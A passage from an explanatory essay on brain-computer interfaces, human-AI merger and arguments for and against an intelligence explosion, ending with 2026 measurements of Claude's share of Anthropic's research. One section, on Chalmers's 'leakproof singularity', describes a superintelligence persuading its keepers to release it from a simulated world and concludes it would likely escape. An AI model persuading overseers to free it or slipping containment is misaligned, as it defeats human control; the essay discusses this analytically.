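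A device could extract more than its user chooses to express, such as a word the user considered and rejected or an emotion the user would prefer to hide. But Jiang points out that the user would still have to approve such signals before they became the user's statements, and approving them takes time. This distinction also explains a company benchmark that seems to exceed the limit. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives its device a rate of over 200 bits per second, more than twenty times the first figures reported for Neuralink's. The company played sounds to sheep and worked out from their brain signals which sounds they had heard. This is a fair measure of the hardware, but it doesn't measure how fast a user can deliberately express something, because the sheep were only hearing sounds.

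The 10-bit estimate comes from people acting through their bodies, and Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans might exist inside the brain, though nobody has measured one. Even at this slow rate, a person can direct a very capable machine, provided that the directions are general. An instruction of twenty words takes about ten seconds to give, and an AI system may then work on it for a day. But the person cannot take part in most of the decisions of a machine that makes thousands of them a second.

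This argument counts less against Kurzweil's forecast than against Musk's hope of a faster channel. Artificial neurons connected to the neocortex would help form thoughts instead of carrying finished messages, so they might let a person make choices faster. But they would be a different kind of device from those described above, which all transmit decisions the biological brain has already made.

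### Restoring a function and adding intelligence

*The Merge*'s profile of Arbaugh for *Life* magazine (Vance) describes AI as something he would have "fused right into his brain". The implant does much less. Arbaugh, whom an accident left paralysed from the neck down, thinks about where he wants a cursor to go, and electrodes in his motor cortex send that intention to a computer. He uses it to play chess and video games, and it has given him back a great deal of independence. The implant lets him move the chess pieces but doesn't help him find the moves.

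In judging whether a brain implant adds intelligence, the relevant comparison is between its user and an able-bodied person, not the same patient before surgery. The UC Davis implant let its user communicate about nine times faster than he could with his head mouse, which transformed his life, but he still communicates at about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. When Card and colleagues tested him on a grid of large squares, he did better selecting them by looking at them (2.59 bits per second) than with the neural cursor (1.67), though the neural cursor was much better for small squares. Neuralink's cursor record is an exception, since it slightly exceeds what most people achieve with a mouse, but pointing faster adds very little to anyone's intelligence.

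Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, says the company is building a "conduit between human intention and AI" that will let users query AI models more effectively. This would be valuable for people who cannot speak or type. Other people can already query an AI model by talking to it, at more than twice the speed of the best speech implant, and they have not merged with it in Kurzweil's sense.

One finding is more encouraging for a merger. The faster of the two people who typed by implant began at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that his decoder's design stayed the same throughout and its accuracy hardly changed, so his brain seems to have learned to use the implant better, much as people improve when they learn to type with their hands. Kurzweil's merger would require brains to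 adapt in this way on a far larger scale.

To add knowledge or reasoning, a device would also have to put useful information into the brain. The nearest results come from memory research. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns in epilepsy patients' hippocampi when they remembered images successfully. Stimulating the hippocampus with similar patterns then improved the patients' recall by about a third. This goes further than restoring movement, but the stimulation helped patients store what they had seen without supplying any facts. Jiang thinks skills will be especially hard to install. A pianist's skill is fitted to the muscles and habits of correction of a particular pair of hands, so copying the activity of one pianist's cortex into another person's would not transfer the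 skill.

### What a person adds once the machine is better

Even if engineers solve all of these problems, it is not obvious what a person would contribute to a mind shared with a machine that might be better at nearly everything. Chess players have spent almost thirty years finding out what a person contributes when working with a computer.

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, organised the first prominent match between human-computer teams in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used several chess programs on three computers and beat a grandmaster's team in the final. They knew which program to trust in which kind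 of position, and when to make it search deeper. Kasparov concluded in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

This result was widely used to argue that people would always have a place beside machines, but the advantage did not last. Teams still won more games than unaided programs at a large freestyle event in 2014, but by 2017 a program playing alone could win such a tournament. Today's best programs are so far ahead of the world champion that a player who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Correspondence players, who may consult programs and have days to choose each move, still look for ways to contribute, but at the top level nearly all their games are drawn. A human partner was useful for roughly a decade after machines became the stronger players, while the programs still had weaknesses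 a person could recognise.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better on its own. This shortfall was small but statistically clear, at 0.23 standard deviations.

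The average combines two opposite results that bear directly on a merger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI usually helped, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the result worse. In one experiment, people sorted photographs of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another, on identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 and the two together 69, so people who overruled the AI introduced more errors than they corrected. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work.

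These experiments are dated, because most used systems far weaker than today's and their subjects often had little practice with the machine. Later systems have mostly expanded the group of tasks at which the AI is better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 doctors. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 for those who could not, while GPT-4 scored about 90 on its own. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, perhaps because many used it like a search engine or trusted their first impressions. Training might fix that, but it would largely teach them to defer to the AI.

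The machine's share of the work has grown further in mathematics. AI systems now produce research-level proofs, and a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, can confirm them. In such cases, no person has to supply the main idea or check the reasoning. Mathematicians still choose many of the problems, and they have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They also decide which results matter to them, and many want to understand the proofs.

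Choosing aims may therefore be the human contribution that lasts. Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022) go further in *Human augmentation, not replacement*, arguing that machines can never replace people completely because people will always have to define a machine's intentions. They recommend technology that lets workers choose what to do, even when the machine works out how to do it. This is sensible advice for factories, but the prediction confuses having the right to set aims with contributing skill to the work. People may keep that right without contributing any skill, as the owner of a company does. They would then stay in control for as long as machines respected the arrangement, but this would hardly be a merger of intelligence.

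### Kennedy's hybrid

Kennedy (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*, proposed using implants to prevent the singularity. Philip Kennedy, a neurologist and a pioneer of human brain implants, had electrodes placed in his own brain in the year the paper appeared. By "moment of singularity" he means the point at which AI equals human intelligence, before going on to surpass it. His argument runs as follows:

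1. If electrodes keep improving, surgeons will eventually be able to connect the whole brain to computers.
2. A fully connected person would have total memory, unlimited powers of calculation and instant communication.
3. Such a person would be more intelligent than any computer, so people could stay a step ahead of AI.
4. AI would therefore not surpass people, and the singularity would be delayed or would never happen.

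He imagines the result as a living brain inside a robot body, with machines to supply its blood and oxygen.

Kennedy raises several problems himself. A brain might not be able to absorb so much information. In experiments he cites, monkeys did not at first understand artificial sensations delivered through electrodes, but they later learned to use them. A brain also could not store all the world's knowledge, so he expects hybrids to keep it in the cloud and look it up, perhaps much as we use a search engine. He also worries that brains would run short, because people without bodies would not have children in the usual way. He suggests using banked eggs and sperm or regrowing bodies.

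Progress on the first step has been slow. Twelve years after Kennedy's paper, a Neuralink implant has about a thousand electrodes, while the human cortex has some 16 billion neurons. AI developers have not had to wait for surgeons, safety trials or volunteers, and they can release an improved model to millions of users in a day. Even if a full connection is possible, Kennedy's argument requires it to arrive before machines surpass human intelligence, and at present machines are improving much faster than implants.

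The third step would be doubtful even if the timing worked. Computers already have memory, calculation and communication, so a hybrid gains an advantage over a computer only from whatever its biological brain adds. Human players added a good deal to human-computer chess teams in 2005, but they add almost nothing now. A hybrid could avoid doing worse than its machine half by always accepting the machine's answer, but then the brain would add nothing. To do better, it would need to know when the machine is wrong, and people in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments were poor at this on tasks where the machine was stronger. Kennedy's hybrid would be much more intelligent than an unenhanced person, but he doesn't show that it would be more intelligent than the same computers without the brain.

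If the plan succeeded, it would also bring about another kind of singularity. Vinge counted intimate links between people and computers as one of his routes to superhuman intelligence, and a hybrid that stayed ahead of every AI would leave unaided people just as far behind. Kennedy himself expects governments to want hybrids as soldiers and police, and thinks they could dominate everybody else. He proposes making the technology available to all, but does not explain how to persuade governments that want such power to share it.

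### Schneider's doubt about survival

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind and Society, asks whether a person would survive merging with a machine. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her on two risks. Microchips that replaced parts of the brain might not support consciousness, in which case the enhanced being would behave intelligently but feel nothing. Even if they did, she argues, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." People might unknowingly end their lives by enhancing themselves.

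Schneider developed the argument in her book *Artificial You* (2019), partly against Kurzweil's view of the self. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern that survives while the matter carrying it changes, as a river keeps its form while the water flows through. Schneider replies that radical enhancement changes the pattern as well. If someone gains new senses, a vastly larger memory and quite different ways of reasoning, a theory that identifies the person with the old pattern gives little reason to think they have survived. The theory also has trouble with copies, because a computer that reproduced your pattern while you were still alive would contain someone else, however similar.

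One objection is that people already survive enormous changes. An adult has hardly any of the memories or abilities she had at two, but nobody thinks the toddler died. If gradual growth preserves a person, gradual enhancement might too. Schneider's argument doesn't rule this out, since she says only that the person *may* not survive and doesn't say how many changes are too many. The answer depends largely on what survival requires. If it requires the same living brain, Kennedy's hybrid would survive, because it keeps the whole brain and adds to it, but somebody whose neurons were replaced one by one would not. If it requires continuity of memory and character, both might survive a slow change but not a sudden one.

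Experiments are unlikely to settle whether the original person survives enhancement, because the enhanced being would remember the operation, answer to the old name and sincerely report that all was well either way. Today's implants don't raise this doubt. The man at UC Davis used his to talk to his family and do his job, and nobody has reason to think he became someone else.

Schneider's objection weakens the case for hybrids as a means of human control, though it does not make a merger less likely, since people may take the risk or disbelieve in it. An implant that carries a few bits a second leaves its owner intact but cannot keep that owner level with a machine that thinks better and faster. An enhancement large enough to keep up would have to do most of the thinking itself, and Schneider fears a person might not survive that kind. Kennedy wanted hybrids so that human beings would stay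 ahead of machines, and a hybrid in which the person had not survived would not serve that purpose, even if it outperformed AI at everything.

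## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and Thorstad's reply

Kennedy's hybrids would have to stay ahead of machines that keep improving after surpassing humans. Good was sure that machines would do so, but gave his reasons in only a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned them into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not people merge with the machines. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the argument depends on growth rates that nobody has good reason to expect.

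### From human level to superintelligence

By "AI", Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is that, unless a "defeater" intervenes:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
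3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. Chalmers deliberately keeps the dates loose. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

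Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy how it works. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it faster. Someone who believes that thought depends on a nonphysical process that no engineer could reproduce can reject both reasons. Doubts about whether a machine would be conscious don't affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

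The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce a genius every time. Copying a brain more exactly would not make the copy more intelligent either. Chalmers expects programming and machine learning to be different, because engineers can usually improve a program or train a system for longer.

Chalmers supports the third premise with Good's reasoning. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and each machine can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much, then the fiftieth generation will be at least 117 times as intelligent as the original designer. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halved each time,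 from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, machines could improve forever and never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer.

The thesis needs to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It could also be about programming ability rather than general intelligence, if systems that are better at programming can write systems that are better still. But an explosion would then matter to the rest of us only if other abilities rose along with programming, and Chalmers admits that they might not.

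### Permission as a defeater

Someone who makes the argument from permission can accept all three of Chalmers's premises. People who decide not to build AI+, or who stop others from building it, create what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, where the ability to create more intelligent machines exists but nobody who wants to use it is free to. He thinks this sort of defeater is what would most likely prevent an explosion. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agrees, but adds in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that such a defeater is still not very likely, because political resistance to technology and markets is hard to sustain.

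Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The conversation was informal, but it gives some support to Vinge's view of military competition because the participants know how armed forces think. Their reasoning would be much weaker if each country could check that its rivals had stopped too, which some 2026 proposals are meant to allow.

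The defeater could also come from the machines themselves. Chalmers suggests building the first AI and AI+ systems with a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and concedes that it is very far from foolproof. This approach would also turn the argument from permission into an argument about machines' aims, since people would be relying on the machines to have the aims their designers intended.

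Chalmers also considers machines with no goals of their own, the kind described in the argument from will. They might answer questions or carry out set tasks, and he thinks they would be safer in responsible hands. But he expects that somebody will eventually build machines with minds more like ours. That is a prediction about what people will do, so even if the argument from will is right about obedient machines, the argument from permission is still needed to show that people won't build other kinds.

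### A leakproof singularity, and what might come after

To make testing safer, Chalmers imagines a "leakproof" singularity. Machines would live in a simulated world, perhaps designing better machines there, while people watched and decided whether to let them affect our world. But a machine nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out. Like Vinge's prisoner, a superintelligence that understood people could persuade them to release it, for instance by describing the diseases it could cure. Its keepers would therefore have to stop information about us from getting in, but the design of the simulated world would reveal some. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, though isolation could still help people study earlier and weaker machines.

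This weakens the argument from permission in a way that rivalry between countries does not. The keepers can always refuse, but something far more intelligent than they are has worked out how to get them to agree.

Chalmers sees four possible places for people in a world with superintelligent machines:

- **Extinction:** people die out.
- **Isolation:** people survive but have little or no contact with the machines.
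- **Inferiority:** people share a world with the machines as lesser beings.
- **Integration:** people become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks inferiority might be bearable if the machines cared about our happiness above everything else, but that it would still greatly diminish the significance of our lives. Kurzweil's "transcendent servants" would leave people inferior in this way, even if they looked after them well.

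Chalmers, unlike Kurzweil, treats human integration with machines as only one possible result of a singularity. He allows that enhanced brains might start an intelligence explosion, but suspects that their biological core would soon hold them back. To keep up in the long run, people would probably have to replace that core entirely, part by part or by scanning the brain and running the result on a computer. Hutter similarly expects that if a brain had artificial additions, the explosion would occur in the additions and the biological brain would become superfluous.

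### The growth equation

How explosive the process is depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple equation captures this:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is machine intelligence on some agreed scale, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant c sets the overall pace, and k determines how strongly the machines' present intelligence affects their rate of improvement. At k = 1, machines that are twice as intelligent improve twice as fast. Starting from I = 1, the solutions for three values of k are:

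- k = 0.5: I = (1 + ct/2)²
- k = 1: I = e^(ct)
- k = 1.5: I = 1/(1 − ct/2)²

With c = 0.1 a year, intelligence starts out growing at 10 per cent a year in all three cases:

| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At k = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7. At k = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. At k = 1.5, the first three doublings take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and later ones keep getting shorter, so infinitely many fit into 20 years. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if k is above 1.

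Exponential growth isn't necessarily explosive. Thorstad points out that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Growth is much faster when k is above 1, but nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop being accurate before year 20. We can't tell from the equation how intelligent machines will be when that happens.

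### The speed explosion

Machines could also become faster without becoming any cleverer. Chalmers takes this "speed explosion" from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose it takes two years of work to design processors that are twice as fast, and that machines at human level take over the work. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, and the next takes six months:

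2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both become infinite. After 20 generations, the machines would be about a million times as fast but only 6.7 times as intelligent.

The twentieth generation would also have to go from first idea to working processor in about two minutes. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, since energy and signal speed are limited. He still expects machines to go far beyond our speed and intelligence, because the brain is unlikely to be near the physical limits. But a designer who thinks a million times faster can't make a factory etch chips a million times faster. If every new processor took at least six months to make, growth would be ordinary exponential growth, though the machines would still be 16 times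 faster after four years and about 65,000 times faster after ten.

The philosopher Toby Ord generalises this point in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time it takes to produce each round of improvement, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In the smooth equation, every tiny gain helps with the next one immediately, which hides this requirement. If the machines in the k = 1.5 example improved once a year instead, the value of I would be about 53 after 20 years. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, but he doesn't find it reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup in research from AI would bring a decade of progress every year.

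### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human levels of it. He disputes that their intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth so often ends. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off.

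The best reply is that growth has sometimes moved to a much faster rate and stayed there. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such change would have precedents, though two are little basis for predicting a third.

#### Ideas become harder to find

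Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort about 18-fold. He argues that having machines do the research wouldn't help because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

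That last step is open to doubt, though not in a way that helps Chalmers. Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argues that the difficulty depends partly on who is searching. If ten thousand researchers all adopt one approach, they don't explore ten thousand directions. A million copies of one AI model might likewise all look in the same place.

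A stronger reply is that AI changes the number of researchers as well as their quality. Economists often describe research with an equation that allows for this:

dI/dt = c·L^λ·I^(1 − β)

L is the size of the research workforce. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. When the number of human researchers stays fixed, k is 1 − β, which is always below 1, and Thorstad is right that growth slows. But suppose AI systems do all the research, and I measures how efficiently they run, so that doubling I lets the same computers run twice as many of them. L then rises in step with I, and k becomes 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, for example, k is 0.4 for a fixed human workforce and 1.2 for an automated one. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but only the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for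 it. (Ord notes that this describes an explosion of labour. The machines become more numerous without necessarily becoming more intelligent.)

Whether the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of research is therefore an empirical question, and the first estimates suggest that it does. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare the two using the returns to research effort, which are above 1 when the workforce outpaces the difficulty. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If the returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. Those are big assumptions, and the estimates come from limited data on human researchers. Still, they show that Thorstad's examples of declining productivity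 do not by themselves rule out an explosion.

#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad argues that a single step that is hard to speed up could hold back self-improvement. In his example, if nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous but the other tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole job becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and supplying power are plausible candidates for such a step. This is a good argument against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a dangerous acceleration, because Ord thinks a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade into a year. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but allows that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

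Thorstad also expects hardware to improve more slowly, because transistors are approaching the size of atoms and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues reply that better software can run on existing chips, and that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

#### What more computing power buys

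Finally, Thorstad argues that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power was accompanied by only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

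Ord has a good answer about chess and Go, which is that researchers measure strength at these games with Elo ratings, and these are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This is as much a problem for Chalmers as for Thorstad, because "10 per cent more intelligent" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale. Chalmers says only that the scale should fit our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent, and those judgements are too vague to distinguish exponential from linear growth. More data won't settle this part of the dispute until the two sides agree on what to measure.

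### Turing's example and Bostrom's model

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis, part of the case for explosive growth, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says they differed fairly little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

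Chalmers's argument allows him to drop intelligence and rely on design ability alone. But Thorstad is right that Turing's machines don't show that good designers produce better designers, because those machines couldn't design anything. Evidence for this thesis has to come from machines that do research themselves, and in 2010 there were hardly any. Now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, researchers can begin to test it.

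Thorstad also criticizes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If the machines supply effort in proportion to their intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. This makes k equal to 2, and in his illustration intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

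To show that recalcitrance might fall like this, Bostrom supposes that computing capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, given the 18-fold increase in chip research. He is right about the history, but the correction makes less difference than he suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, far more than the 18-fold rise in effort. If the number of transistors were a measure of intelligence, correcting Bostrom's figures would lower k only from 2 to about 1.8, and growth would still be explosive. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence has risen far more slowly than the number of transistors. That claim is plausible, but it again raises the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence.

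### Walsh's faster dog

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to do much of the hard work of programming it themselves.

Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, points out that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects speed alone to produce intelligence, and Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence for that reason. But the speed explosion begins with machines that can already do a human researcher's job. If such a machine ran a thousand times faster, it could do three years of thinking in about a day, even if its ideas were no better than a human researcher's.

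Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point, since it is only one part of a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. Chalmers needs only that machines become good enough at designing AI, not that human intelligence is special in general. Human ability is a natural benchmark because people have been designing AI. Walsh anticipates this reply and argues that being able to build AI does not guarantee that we can build AI good enough to start an explosion. He is right, and neither of them can settle the question by argument alone.

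Walsh argues that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. By 2016, neural networks had become very good at recognising speech, but this had not improved the method that trained them, which people had improved through hard work. The objection was sound for the systems of the time, which did one narrow job each. It is weaker now because improving a training method is itself a task, and current AI systems do some of that work, though it remains open whether they can do all of it.

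Walsh's appeal to diminishing returns, which draws on Allen's complexity brake, faces the same reply as Thorstad's. Walsh also argues that even exponential improvement can't overcome some mathematical obstacles. Some problems take so many steps that no realistic computer could solve every case, and others have no general method for solving them. But people face these obstacles too. A machine could be vastly better than we are at science and engineering without solving problems that nobody can solve, and Walsh himself notes that AI often works by finding good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case.

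### Does intelligence have a ceiling?

Hutter asks whether there is a most intelligent way to behave. In noughts and crosses there is, since a player who follows a perfect strategy never loses, and a computer a billion times faster can't play any better. If the world contained nothing but this game, computers could get faster forever but there could be no intelligence explosion. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far too much computation, so programs can only get closer to it.

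Hutter thinks the real world may be similar. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it between 0 and 1. An imaginary agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but better machines could keep getting closer to it. Intelligence can't become infinite on this scale, but rescaling can make it look as if it does. For example, if a machine's score I rises steadily towards 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, even though the machine is improving only a little at a time.

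A limit on intelligence would prevent an explosion only if it were not far above human ability. Hutter doubts that people are near the limit, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of it. Machines already far outplay the best people at chess and Go, so human ability was not close to the limit in those games. This doesn't show how much room for improvement there is in politics or medicine, where much of the difficulty may come from missing information rather than a lack of intelligence. Even a small advantage might matter, though, and Hutter compares it to a sprint, where a fraction of a second decides who gets the medal.

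### Computing power and the limits of measurement

The most important empirical dispute may be over how much AI progress depends on computing power for experiments. Suppose a company gains a million AI researchers but no extra computers to test their ideas on. Progress would speed up enormously if careful thought could replace most experiments, but otherwise most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for computers.

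Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. In their main model, the two replace each other readily, and an explosion looks possible. In a second model, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest AI systems, they hardly replace each other, so extra researchers achieve little without more computing power. Which result holds depends on whether small experiments reliably show what works in very large systems. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also note that a single training run can take three months or more, which would limit how short Ord's generation time could become unless developers find ways around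 it.

Even good measurements might come too late to be useful. Ord warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from growth over a short period, because k may change as machines improve. The curves also separate slowly. In the worked example, the machines with k = 1.5 are 8 per cent ahead of those with k = 1 after five years, which would be easy to miss with today's rough tests. After ten years they are 47 per cent ahead, which is hard to overlook, but by then half the time before the equation reaches infinity has passed. People who rely on withholding permission to prevent an explosion might have to withhold it before the evidence is clear.

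## AI systems doing AI research in 2026

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, also published measurements of their own progress. These measurements are better evidence than the announcements for judging whether machines have started to speed up the design of better machines, as Good predicted.

### Who says the singularity has begun

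In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects this and several similar statements. Elon Musk said in January that we had entered the singularity, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on a podcast in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun this year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

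Clark borrowed Vinge's definition, the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. The Collisons called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" and relied on business figures. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe has more than doubled, sign-ups have risen by 50 per cent in a year, and the median new customer earns 50 per cent more than the median new customer of 2025 did at the same stage. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, takes Altman to mean a feedback loop in which AI tools write the software and do the research that improve later AI. Kahn quotes no definition from Musk or Hassabis.

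Stripe's figures fit the conversation Ulam recalled about ever faster technology better than they fit Vinge's singularity, which required superhuman intelligence. None of the six men said that people had merged with machines. Kahn writes that Musk and Altman expect a merger to eventually become our only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. All six run or helped found companies that gain if investors believe what these men say.

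### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared in September. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure:

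1. Staff sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. They grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, rated each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

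"AI leads" is the second-highest level on the scale. 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that at this level people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates", but none of it was fully autonomous.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated itself. The rise from February to August may also have been more gradual than it looks, because a kind of work counts only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of work in February, a modest improvement would have been enough for many of them to start counting at once.

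### From lines of code to faster progress

Anthropic's figures for code depend less on judgement but are harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reported that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In October, Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude's share had passed 90 per cent in September and that code per engineer had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level.

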